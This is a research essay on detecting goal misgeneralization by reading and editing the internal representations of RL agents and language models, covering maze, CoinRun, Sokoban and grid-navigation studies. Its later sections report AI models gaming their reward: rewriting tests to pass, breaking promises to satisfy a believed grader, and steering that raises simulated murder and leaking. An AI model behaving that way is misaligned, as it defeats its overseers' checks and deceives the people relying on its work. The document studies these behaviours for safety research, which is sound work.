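Hilton and colleagues chose these features for their influence on the critic, but the edits changed the agent's actions, so the actor uses the features too. The damage was also specific, since removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent run into buzzsaws but didn't make it clumsy in general.

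Still, the edit increased buzzsaw failures by only about 39 per cent as much as making the buzzsaws invisible did. The network evidently had other ways of detecting them. An edit to a supposed objective could have a weak effect for the same reason, even if the agent uses the feature. These edits concerned hazards rather than the coin, so they show how the agent avoids dying but not where it is trying to go.

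The same work suggests why the features that separate two objectives may be especially hard to read. On average, two researchers judged 20 per cent of the features interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels, and 84 per cent in networks trained on 100,000. Hilton and colleagues propose that interpretable features tend to arise only where training was varied enough, though they call this hypothesis highly unproven and their ratings subjective. In CoinRun, the coin's position relative to the end of the level never varied during training. If the hypothesis is right, the network was unlikely to learn to represent the coin separately from its surroundings.

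### A map inside a language model

An agent can also miss its goal because it is mistaken about where the goal is. Arghal and colleagues looked for such mistakes in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. They gave it a grid written as text, with one symbol per cell, and asked it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, and from open floors to mazes. The study shows how researchers might distinguish a mistaken belief from a different goal, but it can't show a divergence from the training reward, because the goal came from the prompt and the researchers did not compare it with that reward.

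Their probe used the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had started to reason, and the coordinates of one cell to predict whether that cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Running it on every cell produced a map. The best type of probe, a small neural network, classified about 70 per cent of cells correctly, and up to 75.7 per cent in 11 by 11 grids. It found the rough location of the agent and the goal, but it often gave neighbouring cells the same labels, and it recovered walls less reliably. Even in the largest grids, its best guesses for the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from their true positions.

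A linear probe reached only 39.1 per cent in the 11 by 11 grids, and the researchers infer that the model encodes the map non-linearly. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the linear probe could not reproduce a map with scattered walls however the model encoded them. The probe adds a term that depends on the activations to one that depends on the coordinates, so within any one grid it can separate types of cell only with straight lines. A separate linear probe for each cell would be a fairer test.

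Coordinates can also inflate the accuracy of the more flexible probe. For instance, the example grids in the prompt have walls all the way round, and a probe could learn this pattern from the coordinates without using the activations. A probe that received only the coordinates would show how much of the 70 per cent accuracy they explain.

### A mistaken map or another goal

Arghal and colleagues then compared the model's moves with the optimal moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5 per cent of its moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the true map, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the decoded one. They infer that many of the model's failures came from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The same reasoning applies to a claim that an agent's objective differs from its training reward. An agent that walks to the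 wrong cell may be pursuing the right goal if its activations represent the goal as being there.

However, the decoded map also makes some correct moves look like mistakes. The published figures for 15 by 15 grids imply roughly the following split per 100 moves.

| | Optimal on the decoded map | Not optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal on the true map | 66 | 13 |
| Not optimal on the true map | 13 | 8 |

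The decoded map explains 13 moves that the true map does not, but fails to explain another 13 that the true map does. In 7 by 7 grids, out of every 100 moves, it explains about one that the true map does not and fails to explain more than eight that the true map does. If the decoded map matched the model's beliefs exactly, it should predict the model's moves better than the true map. Since it does not, the probe is probably decoding some of those beliefs incorrectly, or the model is using information that the probe does not capture.

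The 57.9 per cent also needs a baseline. A move that is wrong on the true map has some chance of being right on any map with the goal in a different place, especially in open grids, where two of the four moves are often optimal. Scoring the same mistakes on maps decoded from other grids of the same size would estimate this chance.

The researchers suspected that the problem came from using a single best guess for each location. When they allowed 3, 5 or 10 candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more of the model's moves than the true maps did. But with more candidates, a move can count as optimal in more ways, so this comparison needs the same baseline.

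A further experiment used grids containing a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key still looked like a goal but had no use. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of these runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards it. In another set of grids, with two equally short routes and a key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs.

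Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association conflicts with the goal in the prompt. This could amount to a second, weaker objective. But according to the prompt, the model needed a key to open a door, so it may sometimes have wrongly believed that it needed the key to reach the goal. The map probe could not distinguish between these explanations, because it had no category for keys or doors.

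The researchers also tested whether the model used the information they had decoded. They took pairs of 7 by 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and had no optimal move in common. They copied activations from a run on one grid into a run on the other, a method called activation patching. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the positions from which the probes had read the map. Copying all layers at once, either at the symbols describing the grid or just before the answer, did change it. In a control where both grids called for the same move, the move stayed the same in all 144 attempts.

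Copying every layer worked, but this reveals little about where the map is, because replacing everything the model computed from the grid's description is nearly the same as replacing the grid. Copying single layers failed, which is more informative but doesn't prove that the model ignores the map. The model may keep several copies of the map, and it can look back at the grid in the prompt while it reasons. The probes found information about the goal's location, but researchers have not yet found a specific representation of it that controls the model's moves.

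### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* examines a network that received 1 point for each box pushed onto a target, lost 1 for each pushed off, gained 10 for finishing the level and lost 0.1 for every step. An earlier study of the same network, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), argued that understanding how networks represent objectives could help researchers detect and correct goal misgeneralization.

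In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read this network's plans without a probe. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like the board. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, the numbers indicate future movements. For example, a high number on a square in a "box right" channel means that the network will push a box right from that square.

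Erasing what these 59 path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Erasing what the other 37 channels had stored reduced it by 10.5 per cent, and erasing what a random 37 of the path channels had stored reduced it by 41.3 per cent. The researchers then edited various representations to make the network choose a different move, and compared the results with those of probes from earlier work.

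| What the researchers edited | How often the move changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Channels holding the next move across the whole board | 99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Direction from a probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Direction from a probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The probes could predict movements, but they also gave weight to channels that only correlated with the plan, so they were less effective for changing the plan. The agent-movement channels scored lower than the box-movement channels because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves where it was pushing one.

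The channels closest to the output score highest. Editing them is almost the same as editing the move, so it reveals little about the plan and even less about the objective. A successful intervention shows that the agent uses a representation, but researchers still have to establish what it represents.

The path channels also helped to explain a failure outside the training distribution. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. It could solve zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 but failed on larger ones. When it failed another large level, the channels showed that the plan faded as it grew longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 made plans last longer, and the network then solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. Together, the readout and the repair point to a capability failure, whereas behaviour alone would have shown only that the agent didn't finish.

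### From a plan to an objective

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and present the network as a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer. They interpret the strength of a path in the channels as something like the value the network assigns to it. They claim that this value differs from the training reward, though "in benign ways". The training reward penalizes every step, whereas a path's strength does not depend on its length.

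Their evidence includes a level in which a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7. The researchers wrote both routes into the network's starting memory, except for two squares of each. The network completed both and chose the longer one, although its six extra pushes added 0.6 points in step penalties. When they left out three squares of the longer route and two of the shorter, it chose the shorter. They conclude that the network selects the plan that is closer to completion. It normally chooses short routes because it builds plans a few squares at a time, so short ones tend to be completed first.

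This does not show that the network has a different objective. The researchers edited the network's memory to make the shortest route differ from the first route to connect, but did not show that the two differ when the network starts from an ordinary position. They could look for a level where the two differ without any editing. The network extends straight paths more strongly than paths with turns, so a long, straight route might connect before a short, crooked one.

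Even if it did, the network might still have the objective of finishing in as few steps as possible and use an imperfect shortcut to search for routes. The same edit would mislead such a network. Both routes also led to the same target, so the experiment gives no reason to think that the network's objective is to put boxes anywhere else.

The researchers have located a plan, but an objective would be whatever makes the network's plans end at targets rather than at other squares. The best candidates are eight channels that mainly mark the targets' locations, along with the input signals that start new paths at the targets. Researchers could edit both to mark an empty square, much as others have edited cheese-tracking channels in a maze network, and see whether the agent pushes a box there. If it did, they would have evidence that they had located an objective, but that objective would match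 the training reward in every level anyone has described.

### Checks on a readout

Suppose researchers find a direction in a CoinRun network that seems to represent the agent's target. Four checks would expose the main ways this reading could be wrong.

| Check | What to do | What would count against the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out, off-distribution labels | Test the readout on new levels where the coin, the wall and the end are in different places. | It follows one object in training levels and another in the new ones. |
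| Probe capacity | Train the same probe on shuffled labels, on activations from an untrained network, and on coordinates alone. | It does nearly as well without the trained network's activations. |
| Belief or goal | Read where the network represents the coin, separately from the supposed target. | The network represents the coin as being at the end, so the agent may want the coin and be mistaken. |
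| Read or used | Edit the representation to indicate another place, and compare this with random edits of the same size. | The agent doesn't go to the new place, or random edits have the same effect. |

The off-distribution levels need a separate score. If only 5 per cent of the test levels have a displaced coin, a readout that always points to the end of the level will find the coin 95 per cent of the time but miss it in every level that could distinguish the objectives.

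Capacity matters because a powerful probe can solve part of the task itself. Arghal and colleagues trained decoders to predict GPT-OSS-20B's next ten moves from its activations. If the activations encoded where everything was, a decoder might have worked out a route that the model had never planned. They made each decoder predict all ten moves at once, so that it could not base later predictions on earlier ones, and compared decoders with one, two and four layers. After the model had reasoned, the two-layer decoder predicted the model's next move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for random guessing, and outperformed the four-layer decoder. This is some evidence that the decoders weren't working out the route themselves, since a larger one should be better at that. But a larger decoder can also do worse because it overfits, and these had only 3,000 training runs. Training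 the same decoders on an untrained model's activations would be a more direct control.

Researchers need to read an agent's belief and its goal in the same run to tell them apart. If a CoinRun agent heads for the end of the level while its network correctly represents the coin in the middle, ignorance of the coin's position is a poor explanation for its route. This argument works only if the actor has access to that representation, so researchers need to check that the actor uses the represented belief as well as the represented target. They need to test whether editing the representation changes the actor's choices, because an edit to a shared layer could change the critic's estimate without changing the agent's route.

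## Combining the reading with the behaviour

Researchers can check a readout against the agent's behaviour, and the behaviour against the readout, but only if they take the readout before they watch the behaviour. If they first watch an agent run to the end of a level and then search its activations for a direction that represents the end, they will probably find one, whether or not the agent uses it.

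Sharkey and colleagues argue that any description of what part of a network does is a hypothesis until researchers validate it, and they regret that the field has often presented hypotheses as conclusions. A description passes their test if it correctly predicts the network's behaviour, including after an edit. To apply this test to an objective, researchers fix the readout on training inputs, write down the action it predicts on each separating input, run the agent, and compare how well the readout and simple baselines predicted its actions. They then edit the representation on the same inputs and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

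### Predicting before running the agent

Fixing the readout means choosing the layer, the moment in the run at which to take the activations, the probe's weights and any thresholds. Researchers can use training levels to check that the located objective agrees with the training reward there. They also need calibration levels in which the coin and the wall are apart, and should leave these out of the test. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) took a method for steering language models away from cheating on coding tasks and applied it to tasks in ordinary language. The activations were distributed differently in the new tasks, so the researchers similarly used 91 of 400 examples to choose new thresholds and kept the other 309 for testing.

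The timing of the reading matters because activations close to the output may contain little information beyond the chosen action. Before GPT-OSS-20B had reasoned, Arghal and colleagues could predict its next move correctly only 41.5 per cent of the time. After it had reasoned, their predictions were 25 percentage points more accurate, but the accuracy of their decoded maps fell from about 75 to 60 per cent. A late reading may therefore predict the action better but be weaker evidence about the target.

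Suppose the agent starts at cell 5 of the corridor, with the coin at cell 2 and a passable wall at cell 8, and the readout returns cell 10 as the target. The researchers then predict that the agent will go right five times and stay there, whereas the training reward favours going left three times. They write down such a prediction for every separating input before they run the agent on any of them. They also decide in advance how many runs to do and how close to the target counts as arriving, and pair each level with a control that has the coin in its usual place.

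The predictions then have to beat rules that ignore the network. To take some invented numbers, suppose the agent goes to the end in 180 of 200 separating levels. The rule "it always goes to the end" is then right 90 per cent of the time. If the readout is right 95 per cent of the time, its improvement over the rule, as a share of the largest improvement possible, is

$$\frac{0.95-0.90}{1-0.90}=0.5$$

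If the agent had gone to the end in all 200 levels, no readout could have outperformed the rule. The researchers would then need levels in which the readout returned different targets, or they would have to rely on the intervention.

A more demanding baseline uses the agent's other choices. In the scoring model that Brown and Young used, an agent prefers object $A$, with score $s_A$, to object $B$ with probability

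$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

A probe trained on the same choices would show that the activations add information only if it predicted new choices better than these scores do. A readout that had never used the agent's choices could be informative even if it only matched the scores, because it would have reached the same predictions from different evidence.

A test might also give the same answer for every agent. Researchers can check for this by applying the test to agents whose objectives they already know, such as one trained with coins scattered throughout its levels and one rewarded only for reaching the end. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that their first test failed this check. They trained three language models: one to please users, one to please the developer's leadership, and one to please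 the grader, an automated program that scores a model's answers in training. They then changed each model's beliefs about what one party wanted and measured how much its behaviour changed. The behaviour changed by roughly the same amount whichever party the beliefs concerned, so the test couldn't identify which party the model was trying to please. A revised version, in which two parties wanted opposite things, identified the right party for all three models on short programming tasks.

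### Editing the representation

For the intervention, researchers rerun the same levels but edit the representation so that the readout gives a new target. The best target is a place where none of the candidate objectives would send the agent, such as cell 4 in the corridor. An agent whose objective is the coin at cell 2 would pass through cell 4 without stopping, and one whose objective is the wall or the end would go right. If the researchers keep the edit in place throughout the run and the agent takes one step left and stays there, a habit of running right can't explain its behaviour.

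Any edit might change behaviour, so researchers also need a control edit of the same size at the same layer. The forum post *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* shows why. It takes the average difference between a language model's activations on prompts that promised marking by a script and on prompts that promised marking by a person, and uses it as a steering direction. A commenter repeated some of the tests and added a random direction of the same size for comparison. The table gives the rate of harmful behaviour in two simulated scenarios when the commenter pushed the activations backwards or forwards along each direction with equal strength.

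| Scenario | Direction | Pushed backwards | Pushed forwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | Automated grading | 14% | 84% |
| Murder | Random | 54% | 36% |
| Leaking information | Automated grading | 34% | 92% |
| Leaking information | Random | 94% | 48% |

In the leaking scenario, the random direction changed the rate by 46 percentage points, nearly as much as the grading direction, which changed it by 58. A single random direction is therefore a poor control, because nobody can tell whether it is typical. With 100 random directions, researchers could estimate how often an arbitrary edit produces the predicted change. Some of the 100 should be differences between the network's activations on two ordinary levels, because the network may be less sensitive to a purely random direction than to the kinds of variation it normally encounters.

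The same commenter noticed that the original prompts varied both who marked the answer and what they marked it on. The script checked whether an answer was correct, while the person judged its overall quality. When the commenter separated these factors, the part of the direction that concerned correctness moved the leaking rate from 38 to 92 per cent, while the part that concerned who did the marking moved it only from 82 to 90. "Automated grading" was therefore a misleading name for whatever caused the leaking. In the corridor, a direction that seems to represent the end might also represent the wall, so researchers should edit each separately.

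### What each outcome supports

On an input that separates the proxy from the training reward, the readout can indicate the proxy, the training reward or neither, and the agent can likewise pursue either one or neither. The proxy that the readout indicates has to be the same one that the agent pursues. In CoinRun, the critic and the actor had different proxies.

| Readout indicates | Agent serves the proxy | Agent serves the training reward | Agent serves neither |
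|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy | Behavioural divergence that the readout predicted. An intervention can test whether the representation drives it. | No divergence here. The readout is wrong, or the agent does not act on what it represents. | No conclusion about the objective until the agent shows skill in a similar but easier level. |
| The training reward | Behavioural divergence with an unknown cause, such as a habit, a mistaken readout or another representation. | No sign of divergence on these inputs. | Probably a capability failure, if the readout is reliable. |
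| Neither | Behavioural divergence without a located objective. | The agent follows the reward, but researchers have not found what makes it do so. | No conclusion, because both the readout and the agent may have stopped working. |

When the agent serves the proxy but the readout indicates the training reward, researchers can look for another readout that fits the behaviour, but they have to test it on inputs they have not yet used. They should also report how many inputs fall into each cell of the table, because an agent that serves the proxy in 60 per cent of separating levels and the training reward in the rest may have two competing objectives.

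If editing the representation makes the agent competently pursue the new target and the control edits do not, the researchers have evidence that the representation drives the behaviour. If the edit changes only some runs, the representation may be one of several influences. If the edit changes nothing, the result neither proves nor refutes that the representation drives the behaviour, because the edit may have been too weak or may have missed other copies of the information.

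### How much each result contributes

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the evidence can be combined. Suppose researchers consider three explanations for an agent that reaches the coin in training, each with a starting probability: the located proxy drives the agent's actions (0.25), the agent has reflexes that mimic pursuit of the proxy (0.50), or the agent pursues the training reward but lacks the skill to do so in the new levels (0.25). In the test, the agent acts as if it is pursuing the proxy, the readout indicates the proxy, and the intervention changes the behaviour as predicted. The researchers estimate how likely each result would be under each explanation.

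| Explanation | Initial probability | Likelihood of the behaviour | Likelihood of the reading | Likelihood of the intervention result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Located proxy drives action | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reflexes mimic it | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Agent pursues the reward but lacks skill | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Bayes' rule multiplies each initial probability by the likelihoods and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The probability of the first explanation after all three results is

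$$\frac{0.25\times0.9\times0.8\times0.8}{0.25\times0.9\times0.8\times0.8+0.50\times0.9\times0.5\times0.1+0.25\times0.1\times0.2\times0.1}=\frac{0.144}{0.167}\approx0.86$$

The probabilities change as follows along the way.

| Explanation | At the start | After the behaviour | After the reading | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Located proxy drives action | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
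| Reflexes mimic it | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| Agent pursues the reward but lacks skill | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 | Below 0.01 |

The behaviour nearly eliminates the third explanation but doesn't help to choose between the first two, the located proxy and reflexes, because both predict it equally well. The reading favours the located proxy by only 0.8 to 0.5, since a network can represent a place without steering towards it. The intervention result favours it by 8 to 1, since an agent with reflexes would rarely go to a new place when researchers edited a representation it did not use. The intervention therefore contributes most, and on its own would raise the probability of the located proxy from 0.25 to 0.73.

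The factor of 8 depends on the results of the control edits. If those edits sent the agent to the new target in 40 per cent of runs, the researchers could no longer assume a likelihood of 0.1 for the two rival explanations. With a likelihood of 0.4 for each, the final probability would be 0.61.

Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that the results are independent under each explanation. This assumption fails if the researchers chose the readout because it fitted the behaviour. Agreement was then certain whichever explanation was true, so the reading doesn't help distinguish between them, and the final probability falls to 0.79. Choosing the best of many readouts has nearly the same effect. If the researchers try 20, and each independently indicates the proxy with the likelihoods in the table, the chance that at least one does so is above 0.98 under all three explanations.

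Trying many interventions weakens the evidence more. If the researchers tried 20 layers or strengths and reported the one that worked, the chance of at least one success under each of the two rival explanations would be $1-0.9^{20}\approx0.88$, again assuming the attempts were independent. The final probability would then be only 0.47, even with the original reading. The researchers can restore the full strength of the evidence by choosing the layer and strength on one set of levels and repeating the intervention on another.

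Results from different test levels may not be independent evidence. If a probe fails to distinguish the wall from the end, it may give the same wrong reading in 100 levels, and multiplying in its likelihood 100 times would turn one error into near certainty. The calculation also compares only the explanations included in it. An agent that wants the coin but wrongly believes the coin is at the end might produce all three results as often as an agent that wants the end. The evidence would then leave the odds between those two explanations unchanged.

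### Whether goals can be measured

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that neither behavioural nor mechanistic tests can measure goals objectively. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and its behaviour fits all three. In a maze without cheese, every path is equally good for obtaining cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing it. They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness describes how well a system fits the observer's model, not a property of the system itself.

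They have two further objections to looking inside the agent. First, different networks, or different parts of one network, might pursue the same goal in different ways, so a probe may have no common pattern to find. Second, part of an agent's goal may lie outside it. Their example is a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow.

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks do not encode goals directly. But the weights determine everything a network does, so running it on inputs where the two tasks require different answers would reveal which one it had learned. The experiment shows that those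 classifiers could not extract the information from the weights alone, a possibility that Rajcic and Søgaard partly allow for. It is weaker evidence about a readout fitted to the activations of a single network as it acts, because such a readout doesn't depend on different networks encoding a goal in the same way.

The best reply to the wider argument is that researchers can test prediction and control on new inputs however they define a goal. For example, they can check whether an agent stops at cell 4 after the edit. Brown and Young did not have to define "wanting" to predict choices they had left out of their calculations. Researchers also don't need the one correct description of an agent's goal to show that it differs from the training reward. If the reward favours going left, and the agent goes right because of a representation of the end, its goal differs from the reward whether they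 describe that goal as "the end" or "cell 10". In this framework, the mouse that searches for something yellow has a proxy objective, which researchers could test by offering it something yellow other than cheese. They would leave out the maze without cheese because it would not distinguish between the possible objectives.

The reply works for claims about a specific divergence on specified inputs. It does not show that an agent has one true goal, because researchers choose which objectives to compare. They can make the claim that an agent has a goal more meaningful by testing what else it implies, for instance that the agent will find another route if they block the first. If an agent passes many such tests, researchers can make useful predictions about its behaviour, even if philosophers still disagree about whether it really wants anything.

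Two difficulties remain. First, an agent may act purposefully without representing its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study in which activity in the brains of mice tracked their progress through a task, and they suggest that animals need not represent a goal explicitly to reach it. The same might be true of a network, in which case researchers could demonstrate behavioural divergence but never locate an objective. Second, in settings with several agents, the best action for one depends on its guess about the others, and theirs on their guesses about it. Working out what each objective recommends can then become intractable, leaving researchers with no definite prediction. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goals can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

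### Studies that come close

A search of work from 2025 through early October 2026 found no study that meets all five conditions in a system whose objective nobody had planted. Studies of small agents usually fail to locate an objective or to find an ordinary input where it conflicts with the reward. Studies of language models often include convincing interventions, but the models' behaviour tends to depart from what their developers wanted while still earning the training reward.

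Brown and Young did not read an objective from their maze agents' activations. Taufeeque and colleagues' box-pushing network showed a preference that conflicted with its reward only after they edited its memory. Arghal and colleagues studied a model that took its goal from the prompt.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a language model that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, although nobody had prompted it to or planted the behaviour. Its reward depended on running its code against tests, and it learned to rewrite the tests. Its first attempts failed and it went back to solving the problems properly, but it later resumed cheating and succeeded. The researchers also looked for directions in its activations associated with the cheating. Because a successful rewrite earns the reward as written, the model's behaviour departed from its designers' intentions but was still consistent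 with its training reward.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* shows that control can carry over to new inputs, since steering directions from coding tasks also reduced cheating in tasks that involved no code. But when the researchers steered the model towards cheating while it wrote short stories, its characters lied more often, and steering it away from cheating made them lie less often, though the effect was smaller. The direction may therefore represent something broader than cheating, such as dishonesty, and a general tendency is not necessarily an objective.

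Højmark and colleagues come close with versions of OpenAI's o3 model taken from a training run without safety training. They trained the models on invented documents to change what they believed about the grader, then tested whether they would break an explicit promise in order to complete a task. A late version did so 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. This is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader came to drive behaviour in a system where nobody had planted such an objective. However, the researchers did not first locate a representation of the objective. The models also followed what they believed the grader rewarded, so a false belief could make their actions depart from the real training reward without any proxy objective.

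Anthropic combined readouts and interventions in its work on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary, probes on Fable 5 found different internal representations for environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also reports that awareness of the grader increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. But a model can represent a grader without pursuing its approval, for example because knowing how a task will be marked helps it work out what the task requires. Steering could lower the reward in either case, or because it made the model less capable. To distinguish a proxy from the training reward, Anthropic would need inputs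 on which pursuing the grader's approval and earning the training reward required different actions. Such inputs are hard to construct when the grader assigns the reward.

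## A worked case: the maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the mouse agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. They moved the cheese to see where the agent would go, then examined its network for the goals behind its behaviour.

The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Its input is a 64 by 64 pixel image of the entire maze, and it chooses each step from the current image alone. During training, the cheese appeared at random within the 5 by 5 region in the top-right corner. Reaching it earned 10 points and ended the episode. In the tests, the cheese could be anywhere, and reaching it would still have earned 10 points under the training reward.

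### Choosing between the cheese and the corner

These mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner. In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner start out the same, then split at what Mini and colleagues call a decision square. They sampled 10,000 mazes and discarded those without a decision square and those with the cheese in the region where it was placed during training, which left 5,239.

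The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of the mazes. It missed the cheese in about 1,500, but in some of those it did not reach the corner either, so not every miss is evidence of a proxy objective.

The researchers then tried to predict from the layout whether the agent would reach the cheese. A logistic regression on three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always predicting "cheese", so it made about 38 per cent fewer errors. For each of the three distances, the agent was less likely to reach the cheese when the distance was longer.

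| Distance left out of the regression | Accuracy with the other two |
|---|---|
| Straight line from the cheese to the top-right square | 75.9% |
| Steps from the decision square to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Straight line from the decision square to the cheese | 81.7% |

The number of steps could matter simply because a longer route offers more chances to go astray. To check this, the researchers edited a maze to lengthen the route to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances. The agent became far less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square, so accumulated mistakes do not fully explain the effect. The evidence for the third distance is weaker, because that distance is strongly correlated with the number of steps and the team lost no accuracy by leaving it out in a second batch of 10,000 runs.

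Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent pursues different goals in different conditions. The regression shows that its choices depend on the layout, but learned reactions could also explain that dependence.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, one layer produces 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers laid out roughly like the maze. The researchers placed the cheese in different parts of the same maze and watched the channels change. In eleven of them, a patch of high numbers moved with the cheese. In channel 55, for example, the numbers were positive where the cheese was and mostly negative elsewhere. Moving the cheese away from the corner showed that these channels follow the cheese and not its old location.

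To test whether the agent uses the eleven channels, the researchers ran the network on one maze but replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze, a procedure called resampling. If the rest of the network gets only the cheese's location from these channels, resampling should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, resampling changed the agent's most likely action at the decision square 11 per cent of the time when the cheese was in the same place and 40 per cent of the time when it was in a different place.

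The 40 per cent should be judged against a maximum below 100, because even a perfect set of channels would leave many actions unchanged. Reaching a new cheese location often requires the same turn at the fork as reaching the old one. The 40 per cent also includes any changes of action that did not turn the agent towards the new location. A stricter test would include only pairs of mazes in which the two locations require different turns, and would measure how often the agent took the predicted turn.

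The researchers also ran a control with eleven other channels chosen at random. This time they measured the average change in the agent's action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese location changed. But they also had a larger effect than the random channels when the location stayed the same, which should not happen if they carry only the cheese's location. These results were weaker than the researchers expected. They suspect that they had picked channels with an unusually strong influence on behaviour, and note that an average over the whole maze can hide large changes at a few important squares.

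### Redirecting the agent

Next, the researchers changed only one of the layer's 32,768 activations. They set a value in channel 55 to +5.5, at the position corresponding to another part of the maze. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese. It could still find its way through the maze, so the edit did more than disrupt the agent. But the edit did not always work, and it worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner.

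To measure this, they removed the cheese from 100 mazes and targeted every open square in turn. They scored each attempt by the average probability, per step, that the agent would take the direct route:

$$P_{\text{path}}(s_t\mid\pi)=\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

Here $a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}$ are the moves along the only direct route to the target square $s_t$. The average is geometric so that scores for long and short routes can be compared. In 13 by 13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave a score of 0.647, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695.

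These figures are per-step probabilities, not success rates. If every step of a ten-step route had a probability of 0.695, the agent would follow the whole route without a detour only 2.6 per cent of the time, and with 0.647 only 1.3 per cent, though it might still arrive after some wandering. A policy that chose equally among the five possible actions would score 0.2. The unmodified agent already scores well for squares on its usual route, so it is more informative to compare the edited agent's score for a square with the unmodified agent's score for the same square. On average, editing raised the score at every distance from the route to the corner.

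Moving the real cheese to the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that they did not find. That is plausible, but the gap could also come from their edits, which wrote one fixed number into each channel, whereas real cheese produces a pattern of activity. Copying the activity of the eleven channels from a maze with cheese on the target square would show how much of the gap comes from missing channels and how much from the unnatural edit.

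The researchers also weakened the agent's interest in cheese. They ran the network on a maze with and without its cheese, and subtracted the activations without cheese from those with it to get a "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector from the network's activations as the agent moved through the maze, the agent became much less likely to turn towards the cheese. Adding the vector had no effect.

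### The pull towards the corner

All of these findings concern the cheese, which the agent was rewarded for reaching in training. The eleven channels the researchers identified relate to that rewarded behaviour. They do not explain why the agent runs to the corner, which is the behaviour that diverges from the reward.

Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, later looked for a similar vector for the corner. He subtracted the network's activations on an ordinary maze from its activations on a copy with an extra passage up to the extreme top-right square. Adding this "top-right vector" drew the agent to the corner in many mazes, including some where it had previously stopped at a dead end below the corner. A vector from one maze often worked in another, though one from a small maze sent the agent to the middle of a larger maze. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese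 vector produced both effects.

However, subtracting the top-right vector did almost nothing. The experiment shows how to strengthen the pull towards the corner, but not which part of the network normally produces it. The vector also covers all 32,768 activations in the layer and comes from a change to the walls. It may therefore signal to the rest of the network that a path to the corner is open, which is a fact about the maze and not a goal.

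In a later project, another researcher examined the last convolutional layer, which is closer to the output. The researcher compared two mazes that differed by one wall, so that the way to the cheese led up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 responded very differently to the two. When the cheese was in its training region, high activity in this channel meant that the way to the cheese almost certainly led up. When the cheese was elsewhere, high activity no longer meant this, but the mouse still followed the signal. In a selected set of large mazes where the channel was highly active, the mouse went up 95 per cent of the time and usually missed the cheese. After the researcher edited the channel, the mouse found the cheese in 52 per cent of 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, compared with 40 per cent before the edit.

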